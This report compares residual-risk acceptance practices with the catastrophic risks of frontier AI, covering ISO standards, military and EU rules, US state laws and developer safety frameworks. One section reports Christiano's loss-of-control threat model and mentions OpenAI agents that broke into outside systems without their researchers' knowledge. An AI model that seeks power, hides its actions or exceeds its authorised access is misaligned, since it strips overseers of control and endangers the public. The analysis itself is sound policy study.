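# Whether accepting residual risk can govern irreversible catastrophic AI failures

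## What does it mean to accept a residual risk?

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a known residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. The practice is routine, and in ordinary settings hardly anyone objects to it. A bank that launches a payment app, or a factory that keeps an old boiler running for another year, cannot remove every way in which things might go wrong, so a senior person judges the remaining risk small enough and signs off on it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make the same kind of decision whenever they train or release a model. Their residual risk may include disasters that kill very large numbers of people or put AI systems permanently beyond human control. People disagree about whether anyone can legitimately accept a risk of that kind.

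### The cycle and its vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary*, 2022). This definition covers unexpected benefits as well as harms. Safety engineers use a narrower one, the probability of harm to people combined with its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review comparing AI practice with older methods, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues prefer the narrower definition for frontier AI, where the main aim is to protect human life.

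Before starting the risk management cycle, an organisation sets its risk criteria, the levels against which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria have to come first because an organisation that sets them after seeing the result can choose criteria that the result meets. Ziosi and colleagues cite the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The organisation then identifies what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences. Next it estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk doesn't meet them, the organisation treats it and repeats the analysis until the remaining risk does or the organisation gives up the activity.

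An organisation can treat a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by not starting the activity or by stopping it, reduce the risk by making the event less likely or less damaging, or transfer part of the loss to someone else, usually an insurer. It can also accept the risk, which means knowingly retaining it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), reserves acceptance for risks already within the organisation's tolerance. It suggests avoidance where no cost-effective measure would bring a risk within that tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues do not count transfer or acceptance as mitigation because neither reduces harm. Accepting a risk settles who answers for it without making the event any less likely.

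A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. Some controls prevent an event or deter the people who might cause it, while others detect it or limit the damage afterwards. Inherent risk is the level of risk before any controls, and residual risk is the level that remains after them. ISO cautions that controls do not always have the effect people assume, and that residual risk can contain risks nobody has identified. An estimate of residual risk is therefore only as good as the estimate of how well the controls work, and a person who accepts the known residual risk also accepts any risks the analysts missed.

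That person or body is the risk owner, who is answerable for the risk and authorised to decide about it. The owner needs that authority because someone who answers for a risk but has no power to change it can only take the blame. ISO defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or another affected party, to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from SaferAI, instead defines the tolerance for AI risk as the total risk that society is willing to accept. Under this proposal, regulators should in principle set that total, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic aircraft failures. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a risk that affects only one firm.

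### An ordinary case

Suppose a retailer runs an AI support agent, a program that uses a language model to answer customers' questions and look up their orders. The firm's analysts worry that someone could trick the agent into disclosing other customers' records. They put the chance of a leak at 20% a year and its cost at $2 million, including the investigation, compensation and lost business. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $400,000 a year. This is a simple case of an expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

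The firm restricts the agent to the logged-in customer's records and adds a monitor that blocks any message containing someone else's details. The analysts now put the chance of a leak at 2%, which brings the expected loss down to $40,000. These controls reduce the expected loss by $360,000 a year, so they are worth buying at any price below that. A supplier then offers another control that would halve the remaining chance for $150,000 a year.

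| State of the system | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No controls (inherent risk) | 20% | $400,000 |
| Controls in place (residual risk) | 2% | $40,000 |
| Further control added, for $150,000 a year | 1% | $20,000 |

The further control would save $20,000, so the risk owner, say the head of customer operations, turns it down and signs off on the remaining risk. The entry in the risk register, the firm's running list of its risks, records the estimates, the controls, the owner's name and the reason for stopping there. It also sets a review in twelve months, or sooner if the agent gains access to new kinds of data.

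The decision would stand even if the analysts' estimates were somewhat off. For the further control to pay for itself, a leak would have to cost $15 million, or the chance left by the existing controls would have to be 15%. Two million dollars is on the low side for a leak. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach worldwide at $4.99 million, based on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM sells security products, so it has some interest in a high number. But even if a leak cost $5 million, the supplier's control would save only $50,000 a year, less than its $150,000 cost.

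Signing is reasonable only if the firm can also survive a bad year, because the $40,000 is an average. In most years the firm loses nothing, and in about one year in fifty it loses around $2 million. This firm can survive that loss. The loss is bounded because the agent can reach only a limited number of records. An insurer will cover part of it, although Quinn and colleagues point out that no policy covers the loss of customers' trust. The firm can also repair most of the damage by fixing the security flaw and compensating the people affected, and it can use what it learned to improve its estimates for the next review.

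Finally, most of the loss falls on the firm that made the decision. The owner has a strong reason to be honest about the 2% because the same budget that keeps the $150,000 would pay for a leak. Customers whose details get out also suffer some harm, and they never agreed to the risk, but they can seek compensation or take their business elsewhere.

### The failures at issue

Two kinds of AI failure challenge this practice. The first is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The second is a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by people who could not have made or used it without an AI model's help. Campos and colleagues note that expert warnings about frontier AI include such weapons and even human extinction. Both kinds of failure are tail risks, outcomes with low estimated probability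 and very large harm. Extinction and a permanent loss of control are also irreversible catastrophes, meaning disasters after which the earlier state cannot be restored. A weapons attack need not be irreversible in this sense, because a society might rebuild after an attack that killed a million people. But the deaths could not be undone, and a sufficiently contagious engineered disease might destroy the society altogether.

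Ordinary risk acceptance works well enough for many frontier model failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, which is expensive but repairable. In the extreme cases, the features that made the retailer's decision reasonable may all be missing. The loss may have no upper limit, in which case there is no break-even figure like the retailer's $15 million. No insurer could pay for the death of most of its policyholders. A review date is of little use if nobody is able to hold the review. Nearly all the harm would fall on people outside the company, most of whom had no part in the decision and would have nobody to claim against afterwards. The retailer's analysts could also estimate a frequency from hundreds of real breaches, but no such record exists for losses of control over superhuman AI.

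These worries matter because a person newly responsible for overseeing the remaining risk does not consider it negligible. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, later appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In September 2026 he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was "on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level".

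Christiano's argument starts from the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems that could fully automate this research within 18 months; Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in training methods yields more and better automated researchers, which make further improvements. If this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligent systems.

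The other part of the argument concerns the goals such systems would pursue. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent trained this way might come to pursue goals that only correlated with high scores in training, and might seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done to reach them. Christiano thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano's appointment followed a series of cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers. The break-ins show that agents entered systems without authorisation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would try to take control permanently.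 Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

In a footnote he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his own beliefs and that he has no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. They imply that he expects the danger to grow, since a constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years. He doesn't say what level of risk would be acceptable, but he writes that reaching it would take coordination within and between countries, although individual developers have a lot of power to improve the situation, including by slowing down. If he is right, no company's risk owner fully meets the definition of a risk owner, because no single company has the authority to do everything needed to reduce the risk to that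 level.

Other people consider such scenarios remote, and they can dispute the argument at several points. Full automation of research may be much further away than OpenAI predicts. The feedback loop may stall because computing power runs short or because each discovery is harder than the last, and Christiano himself calls the evidence on this point very uncertain. Developers may also learn to correct misbehaviour in their agents well before those agents are powerful enough to resist. How reassuring these possibilities are depends on how far they lower the risk. Someone who thinks Christiano's 4% estimate is forty times too high still puts the risk at one in a thousand for the coming year, which is ten times the level that the British nuclear industry treats as unacceptable for a risk of death at a single plant. The comparison is rough, because engineers calculate a plant's risk by tracing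 the paths to failure step by step, while Christiano's figure is a personal judgement. But the risk would fall to that industry's "broadly acceptable" line of one in a million only if his estimate were 40,000 times too high.

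## What do standards and laws let a senior owner accept?

A frontier AI developer can accept a residual risk under several laws and voluntary standards. These differ over whose losses the developer must count, who must sign, and whether any risk is too great for anyone to accept. Most set no limit and leave the acceptable level to the organisation that creates the risk.

### Standards for running an organisation

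ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. The organisation decides how much risk to take in pursuing them, and it may retain a risk if the decision is informed. A stranger's death therefore counts because the organisation aims not to kill people, because the law forbids causing it, or because it would cost the organisation money and damage its reputation. ISO asks organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, so a firm can't cite the standard to justify ignoring outsiders. But a firm that gives outsiders little weight can follow the standard faithfully and still accept a risk they would refuse. ISO 31000 is guidance and contains no requirements that an auditor could certify a firm against, and senior managers decide who may accept which risks.

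ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, turns much of this into requirements for organisations that build or use AI. An organisation must take its AI risks through the usual cycle, from setting criteria to planning controls. When it assesses them, it must consider the possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and estimate the likelihood "where applicable". Under clause 6.1.3, it must then get approval from "the designated management" for its treatment plan and to accept the residual AI risks.

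ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires the organisation to consider other people's losses directly. It doesn't specify how senior the designated management must be, and the same clause applies to a film recommender and to a model that could help somebody build a weapon. An auditor can check that the criteria exist, that somebody compared the risk with them and that the right manager signed, but has no basis for finding that the accepted risk was too high, because the standard sets no maximum.

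Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment, but this doesn't limit the risk that management can accept. The organisation itself assesses how deploying an AI system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways could affect individuals, groups and societies. It documents the result, decides which interested parties may see it, and then only has to "consider" it in the risk assessment. If the assessors found a real chance of mass deaths, the designated management could still accept the risk after considering that finding. The requirement has some use, since managers who have the finding in writing can't later claim they didn't know.

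ISO/IEC also let an organisation choose a definition of risk that suits its field, and give the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 as an example. A developer that used that definition would work from a quite different idea of acceptability.

### Standards for safe products

Guide 51 is a set of instructions for committees that write safety standards. It uses the safety engineers' narrower definition of risk and defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. Under this definition, a manufacturer cannot make a risk tolerable by deciding that its own goals justify it.

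Society's values are hard to determine. Guide 51 contains no procedure for asking people about them, so regulators and the standards committees have to judge them. This works fairly well for boilers and power tools, because decades of accidents, lawsuits and inspections have given committees some evidence of what people will tolerate. A committee writing a standard for loss of control over AI would lack that evidence. It would also have to decide which society's values to apply, because the harm could reach every country.

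ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, applies the same idea in a strictly regulated industry. The manufacturer's top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. Engineers then reduce each risk. If a residual risk still fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the device's medical benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer must change the device or its intended use, or treat the risk as unacceptable. The standard therefore allows a risk to be refused, but the decision depends on the benefit, so a heart valve may carry a risk that nobody would tolerate in a thermometer.

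That comparison is easier to defend for a patient than for the public. The patient who might die from the valve is also the one it might save, and a doctor can explain the odds before the operation. A developer that weighed a small chance of human extinction against medical advances would be making the trade for people nobody had asked. Also, if a large enough benefit can justify any risk, a company that expects its product to cure most diseases could justify accepting considerable danger.

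Manufacturers and regulators have also disagreed about how far a company must reduce a risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this dispute through European medical device rules. European law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". A 2009 edition of ISO 14971 treated this as much the same as reducing them "as low as reasonably practicable", which leaves some room for considering cost. The European Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account when deciding how far to reduce a risk.

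The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer should stop adding safety measures, since one more is nearly always possible. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. This evidence is anecdotal, and we can't tell from it how common the concealment was. But it suggests that under strict-sounding rules, companies may go on weighing money against safety where the regulator can't see.

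### A more senior signature for a graver risk

In the US military, the size of a risk determines who must sign to accept it. The military's standard, MIL-STD-882E (catalogued as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), applies to hardware and software across the Department of Defense. Engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from those that remain. They then place each hazard in a matrix with four classes of severity and six levels of probability, the lowest of which is for eliminated hazards.

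The top severity class, "catastrophic", starts at a single death. It also includes permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more. Who signs for a hazard in this class depends only on its probability.

| Probability over the life of an item | Suggested range | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | One in 1,000 or higher | High | The top procurement official of a military service or other component |
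| Remote | From one in a million up to one in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Below one in a million | Medium | The manager of the programme |

AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to military procurement, explains that the standard leaves the choice of signatories to separate Department of Defense instructions. For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally concur before the official accepts the risk. This gives people exposed to the risk an unusually direct part in the decision. For example, a pilot's command can object to an aircraft its pilots will have to fly, although people who live under the flight path have no representative in the decision. In an AI catastrophe, nearly everyone would be in the same position as the people under the flight path.

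The matrix has two weaknesses when the possible harm is very large. First, somebody has the authority to accept each level of risk, so a graver risk needs more senior approval but never has to be refused. Second, the top severity class has a minimum but no maximum. Suppose one hazard could kill a single mechanic and another could kill all eight billion people alive, each with a probability of one in two million. The expected number of deaths is 0.0000005 for the first and 4,000 for the second. Both hazards count as catastrophic and improbable, so both are medium risks that a programme manager could accept.

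The matrix is designed for aircraft, vehicles and weapons, whose accidents have natural limits. Military departments can also approve a tailored version, and the Department of Defense manages the safety of nuclear weapons under additional rules. A frontier AI developer that adopted the standard would need to add at least one more severity class and decide whether anyone could accept risks in the highest class.

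### Signing on behalf of the nation

American rules for government computer systems require a public official to sign off on the risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an authorising official as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. An older definition in its glossary covers risks to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals. A newer one, from 2015, adds other organisations and "the Nation". ATO Pathways' *CA-6* reproduces the version of the rule for cloud services that federal agencies buy, under which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk" to all of these.

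*Security Authorization*, the security company Tenable's copy of an earlier version of the rule, describes authorisation as an inherently federal responsibility. A contractor may build the system and write the whole security file, but a federal official has to accept the risk. This makes sense because someone who accepts a risk for the nation should answer to it, and an official answers to an elected government that can remove them.

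Under this arrangement, the official decides whether a system may operate for the government, but has no say over whether a company trains a model or sells it to everyone else. The official also signs on behalf of only one nation, while a runaway AI system or an engineered disease would affect others too.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST is revising, is voluntary guidance for private companies. It has much in common with ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has published a table matching the two. Under the framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and the organisation sets and documents its own risk tolerance. Before deployment, the organisation should show that a system's residual negative risk doesn't exceed that tolerance. It should also decide whether development or deployment should proceed at all. Accepting a risk is one of its four possible responses.

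One statement in the framework sounds like a limit on acceptable risk. NIST advises that when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment should cease safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, where severe harm is already happening, or where "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, the last example means that any developer whose model carries a catastrophic risk should stop, however small the probability.

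A developer could reply that a risk within its tolerance is not unacceptable, so the advice to stop doesn't apply. NIST gives this reply some support by declining to prescribe a tolerance. But the literal reading explains why NIST listed catastrophic risks as an example of unacceptable ones instead of leaving every case to the organisation. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and because the framework is voluntary, no regulator or court has to decide. Still, this passage is the closest any of these general standards comes to telling a developer to stop.

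### "Judged to be acceptable" in EU law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include those that employers use to select staff, those that banks use to assess borrowers, and those that manufacturers build into regulated products as safety components.

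Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or by what measure. In most cases the provider judges its own system and certifies its own compliance, using technical standards as a guide. Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined what "acceptable" could mean while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", the phrase that had caused trouble for medical devices. The European Parliament wanted the remaining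 risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" after reduction "as far as technically feasible", with experts and outsiders involved where relevant.

The two lawyers preferred the Parliament's approach. In negligence law, courts decide whether someone took reasonable care by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and how far they would make the activity less useful. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless. By the same balancing, a provider should not judge a system's risk acceptable if the system is still too dangerous for the good it does after engineers have done all they can. Under the Commission's draft, the lawyers argued, the "state of the art" would in practice decide how far a provider reduced risk, and that may mean little more than what large technology companies currently do. They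 cited Google's reported decision in 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept from AI after OpenAI had become a serious competitor.

Reasonableness gives companies room to favour themselves, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept. They propose two safeguards, the first of which is to err towards caution. Under the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and some regulators demand a larger disproportion as the risk grows. The retailer in the earlier example could then turn down the supplier's control only by arguing that a cost 7.5 times the benefit was grossly disproportionate. That might be easy to argue if the risk were leaked addresses, but much harder if it were deaths.

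The other safeguard is to give affected groups a say in what risk is acceptable and have a public regulator guide the judgement. The lawyers want this for the sake of legitimacy, because standards committees consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The European Commission itself wrote in 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk for society was "an eminently political responsibility".

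Legislators took only part of this advice. The final Article 9 contains the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible" but no longer has "reasonably" before "judged". The involvement of experts and outsiders remains in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty. The final text also adopts a limit proposed by the Council, which represents national governments. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information. A danger that no known design could reasonably reduce would fall outside the article, even though it might be the danger that most needs a decision to stop.

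Fraser and Bello y Villarino's approach is persuasive for the systems that Article 9 governs. They think the British test also suits AI's "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave risks, and it probably does where the harm is large but limited. What the test would require when the harm is human extinction is less clear. A company can show that a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate only by comparing it with some measure of the loss. If the loss has no upper limit, every precaution short of giving up the project might count as proportionate. In practice, somebody would have to put a figure on the loss, and the test contains no guidance on how to do that.

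### How the EU Code of Practice works

Frontier models themselves fall under a different part of the AI Act, which requires their providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, sets out one way to comply. Its drafters expected only about five to fifteen companies to need it. Commitment 4 of the Code is the most detailed public rule on accepting the residual risk of a frontier model.

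Before reaching Commitment 4, a company that has signed the Code must identify the risks of its model. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company develops scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a label such as "moderate".

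The company must then set its own criteria for accepting risk. For those four risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one above anything the model has reached. These tiers are capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a stop. The company must also explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify its claim that this method keeps the risk at an acceptable level.

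When a company applies the criteria, it must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after testing, for tests that missed some of what it could do, and for safeguards that someone might get around. Suppose a company sets its limit at models that can guide a novice through every step of producing a dangerous virus, and its testers find that a new model manages most of the steps. The model is below the limit, but if better prompting or a few more months of training could push it over, a company with a serious margin would treat it as already over the limit.

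Finally, the company judges each risk and the overall risk. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds these risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, which may mean withholding the model, restricting who can use it, or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Unlike the general standards, the Code commits a company to stopping if the risks do not meet its own criteria.

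The Code is also fairly specific about responsibility. A company can comply by making the executives who run research or product development the owners of the risks their work creates. Another executive without those commercial duties supports and monitors their risk management, and a board committee or similar independent body oversees it. This makes people who can change the model responsible for its risks, but they also have the strongest reasons to release it. How well the risks are managed therefore depends a good deal on how much influence the monitoring executive and the oversight body have.

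The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, represents the public. The company must send it a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what could make that explanation fail, and how the company made its decision. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report first. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. It must also disclose whether governments influence its decisions to proceed, and it may answer that they don't.

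The Code gives little weight to whether a harm is permanent. A company considers whether a harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse" when deciding if a risk is systemic. After that, Commitment 4 doesn't make such a harm harder to accept, although a company could choose to set a larger margin for it. An introductory passage acknowledges that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, but it doesn't turn the principle into a limit.

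Companies write the criteria that decide whether their own risks are acceptable, which could look circular, but a regulator can still reject their reasoning after the fact. If the Commission has serious concerns, the AI Act lets it demand further safeguards, or restrict or recall a model. This is a substantial power over a harmful product that can be withdrawn. It helps less against an irreversible failure, and it depends on the regulator having enough experts to find the flaw in time. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who had led the drafting urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

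### American disclosure laws

American states have mostly avoided saying how much risk is too much. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model might help someone make weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Like the military matrix, the definition sets a minimum level of harm but no higher tiers, so the same duties apply to a risk to 51 people and a risk to everyone.

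California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which is their own set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model. They must follow that framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't designate anyone who must sign for a residual risk, and it doesn't set a maximum for that risk.

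The law makes a company's promises enforceable. A developer that carries on past a certain capability threshold may be breaking the law if it promised to stop there, but not if it never made that promise. This gives every company a reason to promise less. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and explains why. Disclosure can still restrain a company, because journalists, investors and legislators can see a weak framework and object to it.

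New York came closer to limiting how much risk a company may accept. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A court could have decided that a company had accepted too much risk even if the company had met its own criteria. Companies could fairly have complained that nobody knew what counted as unreasonable for a new model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

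Illinois' SB 315 puts more weight on outside audits. An independent auditor can discover that a developer skipped its own tests or overstated its safeguards, which a reader of published documents usually cannot. But an auditor checks conduct against a standard, and if the only standard is the developer's own framework, the developer could pass the audit while accepting a risk most people would consider intolerable.

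The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. None of the reported terms sets a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

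## How do AI companies decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Most laws and standards let the organisation that creates a risk decide how much of it is acceptable, so frontier AI developers use their own safety frameworks. The best-known developers describe what a dangerous model could do, require stronger safeguards once a model can do it, and leave senior people to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework deserves the closest look because in September 2026 the company released a model that it had placed in its highest danger class.

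### Capability thresholds in place of a level of risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds for three kinds of capability, called Tracked Categories. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold when it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

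| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
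| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that reduce the risk enough. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. Under all three Critical entries, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

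Developers use thresholds like these because they can test a model's abilities, but nobody can observe how often AI models cause pandemics. The method works well for weak models. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon adds little to the risk of an attack, so a company can release it without estimating how many people might want to make one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the risk areas it tracked.

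For a model above the threshold, ability is only one part of the risk. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and one in 100 would succeed if the model had no safeguards. Safeguards that stop 99% of those successes would reduce the expected number of attacks from one a year to one a century. If 1,000 people a year try instead, the residual risk is ten times higher, at one expected attack every ten years, even though the model and its safeguards are the same. Crossing a threshold therefore indicates a level of risk only if somebody has also estimated how many people might misuse the model, how often the safeguards would fail and how much harm would follow.

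### What "sufficiently minimize" means at OpenAI

When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach. OpenAI judges the safeguards as a whole by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

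This phrase conflates two ideas that caused trouble in European medical device law. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, whereas a risk is sufficiently small once it falls below some acceptable level. OpenAI does not state that level, so in practice the test is whether its decision-makers are satisfied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does publish examples of evidence it might use, such as how often expert attackers get past a model's refusals, but it calls them illustrative and does not say what results would be good enough.

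OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. OpenAI lists "accepting any residual risks" among that person's responsibilities, which makes them the risk owner, though OpenAI doesn't use that term. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group's participation.

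The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which Christiano has joined, can review the chief executive's decisions and demand information. The full board has the formal power to reverse those decisions or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the board's approval before a release, so the board, like the EU's regulator, might act too late to prevent a permanent failure.

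OpenAI does mention permanence when it decides which harms to track. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains the last condition as harm that people feel immediately once the outcome occurs, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. A sudden harm therefore meets the last condition even if it is repairable, as when a cyberattack shuts down a country's banks for a week. A slow harm that people could still stop does not. Once a risk is on the list, OpenAI applies the same test to irremediable harms as to sudden, repairable ones. Neither OpenAI's definition of severe harm nor the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 has an upper tier.

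On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, and its September documents still use the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability. Some practice has changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and the board's committee may oversee them, but it does not specify how often either does.

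### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions, much like OpenAI's framework, set required safeguards for each capability threshold. The new policy relies more on Risk Reports, public documents in which Anthropic explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards relate to one another, and judges the overall risk. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out the company's planned safety work.

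A Risk Report is closer to ordinary risk management than a threshold is, because it covers the risk that remains after controls. It also depends more on the judgement of the people who write and approve it. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were adequate. Before acting on a decision to proceed, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. The consequences of a failed test are now less certain because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

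Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" that resemble OpenAI's thresholds. A model that reaches one can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so the decision again depends on what the reviewers consider safe enough.

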